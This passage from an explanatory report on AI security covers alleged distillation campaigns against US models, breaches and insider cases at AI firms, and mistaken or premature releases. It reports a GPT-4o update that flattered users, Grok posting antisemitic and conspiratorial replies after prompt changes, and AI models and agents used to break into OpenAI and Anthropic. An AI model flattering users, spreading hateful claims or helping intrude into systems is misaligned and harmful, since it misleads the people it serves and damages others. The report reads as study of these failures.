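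L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Here p is the student's probability for the teacher's token, given the problem and the answer so far. The token adds about 2.3 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.1, but only about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Over many examples, the student learns to answer as the teacher would, including on new problems that resemble those in the set.

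This process does not use the teacher's weights. The API returns text, and training changes only the student's weights. Very different networks can produce the same answers, so the student can have a different size and architecture, and nobody can work out the teacher's full set of weights from ordinary answers. In 2024, however, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover one layer from each of two small OpenAI models, using extra numerical information that the API returned about its answers. One layer is far from a working model, but OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards.

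A thief who takes a model's weights gets much more than a company that distils the model, since weights are the end product of a developer's entire investment, as Gekker and colleagues point out. The company needs a capable model of its own to start from and the computing power to train it. Its model learns only about the subjects the company asked about. If the original model's classifiers block answers about weapons, those answers never reach the new model's training data.

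Distilled models may still be less safe than their teachers. Anthropic argues that they are unlikely to keep the original's guardrails, according to Fox News. This is plausible, since a company that wants useful answers has good reason to throw out the refusals in step 3. But the company could also keep the refusals or add its own safeguards.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model when the terms of use forbid it. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Just Security reported that in February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around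 OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers systematically.

The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so a developer checking one account at a time might notice nothing odd. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

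The US government then made the same accusation. According to PC Gamer, a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly based in China, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". The passage of the memo that became public named no companies, but TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

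On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published their own findings in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies state that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They think the Chinese government was probably aware. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* called the advisory the US government's most detailed public account of the practice yet, and Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlighted its list of which American models each company had targeted.

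The advisory also describes how the companies avoided being cut off. They spread their requests over the developers' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers whose services hide who the customer is. If one route closed, their software switched to another. Teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and the companies used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around the rule that American developers don't serve China. They also checked the quality of the answers, in case a developer was deliberately giving them bad ones.

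Closing accounts does not block every way of copying a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct campaigns may be fairly simple to stop, but that it is much harder to prevent a company from buying other people's conversations with a model. Flaws in a developer's own product can also make copying easier. In October 2026 the security firm Xint announced that its researchers had found a weakness in OpenAI's compaction, the process that condenses a long session so that the model can continue it. The weakness had allowed them to move reasoning from one model to another. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that this might have made distillation cheaper. Xint's work is not evidence that any rival used the weakness.

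Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. After the September advisory, it warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI companies. The six companies have said much less. DeepSeek answered the earlier accusation about R1 when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the model in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. Its reply did not cover the later campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe.

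Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims. The American developers hold the logs that would identify who sent the requests, the Chinese companies hold the records of what went into their models' training, and both have a commercial interest in the answer.

### How much distillation explains

The three agencies write that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and that it significantly shortens their timelines and lowers their costs. Their summary doesn't put a figure on either saving. Just Security's article makes a weaker and more believable claim, that the apparent efficiency of Chinese developers did not come from engineering alone.

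The Chinese companies must have got most of their models' general knowledge from other sources, because these exchanges contained too little text to supply it. If the agencies' "billions of tokens" came from "millions of exchanges", an exchange was perhaps 1,000 tokens long, and the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted across three companies would total about 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many.

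But small amounts of text can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. In an early example, Stanford researchers turned LLaMA into a passable assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. DeepSeek's paper on R1 contains a better test, which compares two ways of improving a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba. The model scored 47% on a hard mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples written or selected with the help of R1.

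A few hundred thousand good examples can improve a smaller model more than extensive training by trial and error. The 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax would therefore be plenty to make a difference, if MiniMax used most of them for training. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek look much less important, though Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own models.

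DeepSeek's experiment also suggests a limit to distillation. The teacher was DeepSeek's own larger model, which the company still had to build. Its researchers concluded that distillation is economical, but that surpassing the state of the art may still require stronger underlying models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not be sure that R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's models. But other groups had reproduced enough of the method that he thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them.

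Distillation therefore seems a good explanation for how an already competent company catches up quickly on a particular skill, such as writing code or using tools, but a poor one for how the company became competent. To estimate fairly how much distillation contributed to a model, the developer would have to train the same underlying model twice, with and without the rival's answers. None of the six companies has published such a comparison.

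## Who has broken into AI companies, and what did they reach?

Outsiders and employees have accessed material they shouldn't have at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. They read staff messages, copied technical documents and opened internal code. No one has publicly reported that any of them reached those companies' model weights. That could mean the weights were well guarded, or that few of these people tried to get them. How each of them got in and where they stopped helps show which explanation is more likely.

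### Attackers from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. OpenAI did not publicly explain how the hacker got in or how the company discovered the breach.

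That reasoning overlooks that a rival developer would find OpenAI engineers' discussions of what works far more useful than the company's customer records. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him but said the dismissal was for other reasons.

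In late November 2023, a group that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft, which develops its own models and has long run OpenAI's on its cloud. The group tried common passwords on many accounts until it got into an old test account with no second login step. From there it reached the email of some employees, including senior leaders and members of the security and legal teams. It seems to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

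Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. The company announced it a week later, saying it had no evidence that the attackers had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. On 8 March, Microsoft reported that the attackers had since used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems, but it did not report that they had reached any model.

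The test account lacked multifactor login, which belongs to SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. So a state intelligence service got in because a defense that should stop amateurs was missing. The case also shows that early statements about a breach may not stay accurate. Microsoft's first announcement may have been correct that day, but emails contain passwords and keys, which an intruder can use to gain further access. Fireworks AI similarly had to expand its account of its own breach.

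### Employees and an intern

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, because a jury heard the evidence. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He pasted the text into another program before uploading it, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. During that year, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and he founded his own AI company in China.

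The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. Developers use such systems to produce model weights, but the charges did not involve the weights of any model.

Google did not notice until December 2023, seven months after the main copying had ended, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He assured the company that he had deleted them. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own start-up, and it then found the earlier uploads. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work in the United States. Google said it had strict safeguards against theft and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement.

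In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to ten. His lawyers had argued that thousands of Google employees could open the same documents, so Google had hardly treated them as secret. The jury rejected this defence, but such wide access was a security problem.

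In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, claiming that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models in July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. The company said it found the copying in a routine review of its security logs, and that he admitted in writing to taking files and trying to hide it. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but the case has not gone to trial. xAI did not publicly list Grok's weights among the files it said he took.

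xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get at its secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to file a new one, because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself. It is awkward for xAI that it published its claim to be secure against motivated non-state attackers in the same month as the first lawsuit. The alleged copying came before the claim and may not have involved what xAI calls critical information, so it doesn't strictly refute it. But a departing engineer is about as ordinary a non-state attacker as a company will meet.

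ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. That October, after rumours had spread online, it said he had maliciously interfered with training runs for a research project. It said that claims of damage to 8,000 chips and millions of dollars in losses were seriously exaggerated, and that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. ByteDance later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

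If ByteDance's account is right, the intern came closer to model weights than anyone else in this section. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped, because the intern did not need to send any data out of the company. With a more capable model, the danger would be a less noticeable change that left the training run working but altered what the model learned.

In the most recent insider case, on 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that sweeps the company's offices for surveillance equipment found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives discussed research and strategy. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) describes the charge against an engineering lead who had joined the company in 2025. The FBI says that he spent the previous week asking a chatbot, through his spouse's account, how to build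 such a device and encrypt its recordings, and that he also used a workplace tool to look up where executives met.

OpenAI restricted his access to its systems and to parts of the office, and put him on leave. But on 5 October he allegedly got back into the conference room and looked behind the television while a security camera filmed him. Around the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing a second recorder in another room. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security, though OpenAI was also coordinating his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disturbing the investigation. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

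These are allegations, and it is unclear what he would have done with the recordings. Neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak when the bureau announced the arrest. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. The sweep found the device within about a week of the first suspicious questions, but most companies don't have a team that searches for hidden devices.

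### Suppliers

Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training examples for AI developers. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it holds information about what those companies are trying to teach their models. In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI services. Users noticed the tampered versions within hours, but many companies had already installed them. At the end of the month, Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

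An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, database records and recorded interviews with job applicants. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI kept working with the company while it investigated, and said the breach had not affected its users' data. Mercor did not hold its clients' weights. The clients' most likely loss was know-how. A competitor could use a set of expert questions and the rules for grading the answers to learn which skills a developer is working on and how it defines a good answer.

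Tampered software also reached OpenAI that spring. Attackers compromised packages from TanStack, a popular set of free tools for building websites, as part of a wider campaign against npm, the public library where programmers get such packages. Anyone who installed a tampered package also ran the attackers' code. According to *openai caught in tanstack npm supply chain chaos* (2026), an unsigned summary of OpenAI's announcement, the attackers infected two employees' laptops and took npm credentials.

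OpenAI said the attackers did not reach customer data, production systems or any software it had released. It still replaced the signing certificates for several desktop products, which let a user's computer check that a program comes from OpenAI. An attacker who had one could pass off a malicious program as ChatGPT. Breaking into a programmer's laptop does not by itself give access to the weights, but programmers' laptops hold keys to other systems, and the attackers were collecting those keys.

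None of the AI companies made a mistake that an audit of its own servers would have found. Mercor's clients relied indirectly on LiteLLM, which Mercor used, though they may never have dealt with LiteLLM's developers. The Fireworks breach spread to Uber and Cursor through the same sort of dependence, and outsiders also used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

### Invited testers

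Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which let outsiders attack their systems within agreed rules and pay them for reporting what they find. In 2026, two such tests got further into leading developers' systems than most publicly known hostile attacks.

Hacktron, a small security company, got into OpenAI's systems with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers began with the public forum where OpenAI's customers ask for help. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, explains that the forum's software relied on an image-processing tool with a known flaw. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum was still running the unfixed version. After taking control of the forum, the researchers used a second flaw, in OpenAI's own login system, to get into the accounts that people who had signed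 in to the forum held on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some were OpenAI employees, and one had linked Codex to the company's internal code.

*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the whole break-in took less than 72 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 helped find the flaw in the image tool but could not produce an attack that worked reliably against the forum's standard set-up. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and the researchers used it to produce a reliable attack overnight. OpenAI's defences had not changed in between. A company that tests its security once a year would have missed this improvement in the tools available to attackers.

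To prove the break-in without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used the employee's account to propose a harmless edit to OpenAI's main internal code repository. According to Deutscher's summary, people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said this repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The researchers dated the break-in to 25 July 2026 in their own post, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), but Deutscher puts it in late June. The researchers wrote that they could in theory also have reached the Slack messages and emails that users had connected to their accounts.

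OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the researchers reported it and paid them $6,500, which is very little for a route to its research code. Hacktron did not report reaching weights, but it stopped on purpose as soon as it had its proof, so its test can't show whether someone who kept going would have reached the models from the code.

In October, the security start-up Cathedral used its AI agents to test Anthropic's security under Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Four former employees of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The agents got in within 12 hours, through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages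 about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting, Anthropic told the Post that the exposed data included business contacts at some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. It said Cathedral had not accessed customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the code of its AI systems or the weights.

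The two companies also disagree about how hard the break-in was. Anthropic said Cathedral had spent several days failing to get into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* concludes that the 12 hours cover only the part of the search that succeeded. If so, the figure makes Cathedral look faster than it was. The switch to suppliers' products is also bad news for Anthropic, since a real attacker would have done the same.

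Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about who noticed what. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Post that monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). "Some" implies that other activity went unflagged. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that nobody has independently settled which account is right.

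Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools to the US government and to companies, and investors value it at $1.4 billion, so a dramatic break-in is good advertising. Anthropic wants customers to trust it. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Post's request. 凤凰网 reports his view that Cathedral had found a significant problem, that everyone has trouble with outside applications connected to company systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

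A Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind. On this evidence, China may well be able to read Anthropic's Slack messages, but the evidence doesn't show that it could take the weights, which are all that Anthropic's security promise covers. However, messages about unreleased models are similar to what OpenAI lost from its forum in 2023, and Anthropic was still keeping such material in ordinary office software three years later.

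Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion and said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. It also switched off the affected products until their makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws.

### What the break-ins have in common

| Case | Way in | Closest known approach to the weights | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Not public | Staff discussions of model design | Not public |
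| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Guessed password | Email, then some source code | Microsoft |
| Google, 2022–23 | Employee | Designs for chips and supercomputer software | Google |
| ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | Intern | Training runs of a research project | Not public |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Employee | Confidential files about Grok | xAI |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (alleged) | Employee | A room where executives discussed research | OpenAI |
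| Mercor, 2026 | Tampered free software | Possibly clients' training material | Users of the software |
| TanStack, 2026 | Tampered free software | Credentials on two OpenAI laptops | Not public |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Outdated forum software and a login flaw | Main internal code repository | Hacktron reported it |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Suppliers' business software | Messages about advanced models | Anthropic in part, then Cathedral |

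In eight of the ten cases, access came through either a person the company had let in or third-party software. The Hacktron case also required a flaw in OpenAI's own login system. The proportion is only a rough guide, because a prosecution needs a suspect and invited testers like to publish, which makes both kinds of case more likely to become public than the work of a patient foreign spy. Still, the cases show that a developer can lose valuable information even if it defends its own servers well.

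The leading developers appear to have stored their weights separately from the email, chat, documents and code that intruders reached, although the evidence for this is mostly their own statements. The separation matters because intruders at NovelAI and Fireworks reached private models through code repositories and customer accounts.

These cases did little to test the separation itself. Ding wanted hardware designs, the group at Microsoft began with its own file, and Hacktron stopped at the first proof. Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came closest to testing the inner defences, and only Anthropic has described those attempts. A determined thief could use what these intruders found, such as code that shows where the weights are stored or the name of an employee who can approve access to them.

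## Which models were released too early, by accident or to the wrong people?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A small group of unauthorised people began using it the same day. They belonged to a private Discord channel that collected information about unreleased AI models. They used Mythos Preview regularly until Bloomberg reported on them on 21 April.

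Anthropic had lost control over who could use the model, although nobody took the weights. Other developers have lost control through clerical mistakes, through protests by testers, or by releasing a model before finishing their own checks.

### How outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group guessed the model's online address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, helped by details from the Mercor breach. Later reports said that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, so the group may have done more than guess.

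Anthropic's list of approved customers did not stop them because a list has no effect unless the computers that run the models enforce it. Those computers check the credential that comes with each request, but they must also check whether it covers the particular model. If they check only that the credential is valid, a contractor with a credential for testing one model can use any other model whose address they can work out, and names that follow a pattern are easy to guess. Anthropic has not published how it had set the permissions, but the reported route suggests a gap of this sort.

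Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". That seems to describe what happened here, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a permission tied to each model is an access control and would probably have stopped the group. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) blames the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. But Anthropic chose the vendor and gave it access, so closing that gap was partly Anthropic's job.

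Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and gave access to around 40 more organisations. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at these companies could probably use the model, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Lindner thought that this made a leak nearly inevitable, which is plausible. He also thought that China must already have got in. That is a guess, but Anthropic's failure to notice the Discord group makes it harder to rule out.

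Anthropic had the means to notice the unauthorised use. In Hart's *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (2026), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable". He pointed out that Anthropic can log and track how people use its models, and that it knew about the Mercor breach before it announced Mythos Preview. The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks, partly so as not to alert Anthropic. It built simple websites instead, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Monitoring for dangerous requests would not flag a simple website. Anthropic needed to check who was sending the requests, which should have been manageable with about 50 approved organisations.

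Anthropic said it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would mean the problem was much larger than one guessable address.

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account that access was cut off within 90 minutes. Quiroz-Gutierrez was most likely repeating Bloomberg's report from two days earlier.

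This happened just after Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to improve its security. Anthropic wrote in August that it had started this work in early April, after concluding that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. These steps make theft harder, but they would not necessarily stop a contractor from using a model without permission. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing practices for partners that use Mythos 5, the successor without cyber safeguards. The practices it had already given outside testers mostly covered sandboxes and monitoring.

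### Disclosures by mistake and in protest

The public learned of Mythos through a mistake on Anthropic's website. The company prepared and published its web pages with an outside content management system, which made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed a setting. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Most were leftover images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of Mythos.

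*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic closed the data store on the day Fortune told it about the problem, and blamed "human error" in the configuration. It is not clear how long the files had been open. The leak gave nobody access to the model, and Anthropic announced the model 12 days later, so the damage was mostly embarrassment. A system that kept files private by default would have prevented the leak.

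Less than a week after closing the store, Anthropic made a more damaging mistake when it exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Companies usually publish such a program in a compressed form that people can't easily read, but version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a file that lets programmers recover the original code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The code ran to more than 512,000 lines.

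The code was the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions for using tools and some of its guardrails. It did not include Claude's weights. Competitors could study the code to improve their own agents, and attackers could search it for ways around the guardrails.

Anthropic removed the package promptly, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub. Anthropic then sent GitHub many takedown requests. According to IANS's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026), these failed to contain the code, partly because programmers had rewritten it or converted it for other systems. Companies that lose weights have much the same problem.

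Anthropic called the leak of Claude Code's source code "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks. Anthropic said nobody had bypassed them, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). If Anthropic is right, that is arguably worse, because the normal checks let through half a million lines of private code. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, which gave the company 13 months to add a check for this kind of error.

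OpenAI lost control of its video generator Sora on 26 November 2024. It had given several hundred artists early access, and a group of them protested by putting up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make Sora videos using the artists' access. In an open letter, they complained that a company worth $150 billion was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it.

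OpenAI cut the page off after about three hours by suspending access for all the early testers. The public got no lasting copy of the model, and OpenAI released Sora to paying customers less than two weeks later. As with Mythos Preview, the outsiders used a valid credential. OpenAI relied on the testers not to share their access. A technical limit, such as restricting each tester to one device or a few videos, would have made the protest less effective.

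### Releases ahead of the developer's own checks

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in the New York Times in June 2024.

Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After looking further, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The journalist Keach Hagey later wrote that OpenAI's own board of directors had not known about the tests, and that one director heard about them from an employee. It is unclear whether anyone at Microsoft knowingly ignored the safety board or did not think a small test needed approval.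 Microsoft's wrong denial suggests that, a year and a half after the tests, its spokespeople had no reliable record of which model had gone to which users.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, without first testing how readily the models produced abusive or hateful text. The team withdrew the weights about a day later and apologised, saying it had accidentally missed this required toxicity test because it was unfamiliar with the release process. It promised to publish the models again after testing them, but apparently never did.

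The withdrawal achieved little, because people had already downloaded the weights and soon reposted them. The risk was probably small, since the team built the models on weights Mistral had already published. But a developer that can't recall its weights needs the test result before release, and the simplest protection would be a publishing system that blocks uploads until that result is recorded.

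In late March 2025, Google deliberately released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. The release did not include a report on the model's safety tests and limitations, known as a model card or system card. In July 2023, Google and other developers had promised the White House that they would publish such a report with each major new model. Google had made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

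According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google did not answer their question about whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Elsewhere, it said that the release was experimental and that the model card would follow when the model became generally available. The experimental label meant little to the public, who could soon use the model for free.

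Google published a short model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. The promise was meant to let outsiders see the safety tests when people started using the model, and Google broke it in that respect. The delay is not evidence that the model was unsafe, since Google may well have completed every test on time. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research agent weeks after launch, and critics said Meta's report on Llama 4 had too little detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to meet even these basic commitments were releasing models too quickly.

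### Updates that developers had to undo

Developers also change models that are already in use, often with less scrutiny than a new model gets. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people. It praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and agreed with users who were angry or confused.

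OpenAI published an unusually frank explanation a week later. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. The company thought the added signal had weakened the one that had been holding flattery in check. The new version did well on standard tests, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, so it weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and decided to release the model.

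Users noticed within days. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April as a stopgap and began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day. It promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release even when other results look good, and to add tests for flattery. OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong decision. Because testers had warned the company, this is the clearest case of a developer releasing a model despite evidence of a problem.

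xAI had to undo two changes to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, within two months. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and had got around the company's review process. It corrected the prompt within a day. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

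Three months earlier, an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI had reversed that change too, so it already knew that one person could alter Grok's answers to millions of people.

Grok failed again late on 7 July, when it began to praise Hitler and post antisemitic remarks. At one point it called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, an update to the software around the model had restored old instructions that told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok replied in kind. xAI switched off Grok's public replies after about 16 hours, then removed the instructions and apologised.

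By this account, the May reforms did not help because their review covered edits to the prompt, and the fault came in through the surrounding software. A better check would have tested the bot's answers to hostile posts before each update, whatever part of the system the update changed. xAI did not say why the old instructions were still in the software, or whether anyone had tested the update first. The round-the-clock monitoring it had promised in May was also slow, given that the posts were public and many users were complaining about them.

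### Mistakes and decisions

| Case | Check that failed or was missing | Mistake or decision | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview access | Apparently, limits on which models a contractor could use | Mistake that outsiders exploited | Two weeks, but 90 minutes once Anthropic knew |
| Mythos draft | Privacy setting on uploaded files | Mistake | Same day Fortune told Anthropic |
| Claude Code source | Inspection of the finished package | Mistake | Prompt, but copies remain |
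| Sora | Limits on testers sharing access | Testers' decision | About three hours |
| GPT-4 in India | Joint safety board's approval | Unclear | Not public |
| WizardLM-2 | Toxicity test | Mistake | About a day, but copies remain |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published safety report | Google's decision | Report about three weeks late |
| GPT-4o update | Test for flattery | OpenAI's decision | About four days |
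| Grok, May 2025 | Review of prompt changes | One person's decision, against company rules | Within a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unclear | Mistake, by xAI's account | About 16 hours |

The companies made all these reversals themselves, whereas the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026. The companies generally acted fast once they knew something was wrong. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google kept available despite knowing from the start that the report was missing.

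Mistakes of this kind are fairly easy to prevent. A company can make files private by default, scan a package for source maps, or block an upload until a test is complete, without slowing research much. A checklist would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had heard the testers' doubts before it released the model. Preventing a bad decision requires someone who has the authority to delay a release and is willing to use it when a competitor has just launched something new.

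The distinction between an accident and a decision gets weaker when a mistake happens again. Anthropic's first leak of Claude Code's source was an ordinary accident, and so was xAI's first failure to review a change to Grok. After that, both companies knew about the risk, and management decided how much effort to put into preventing a repeat.

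## How well have safeguards on released models held?

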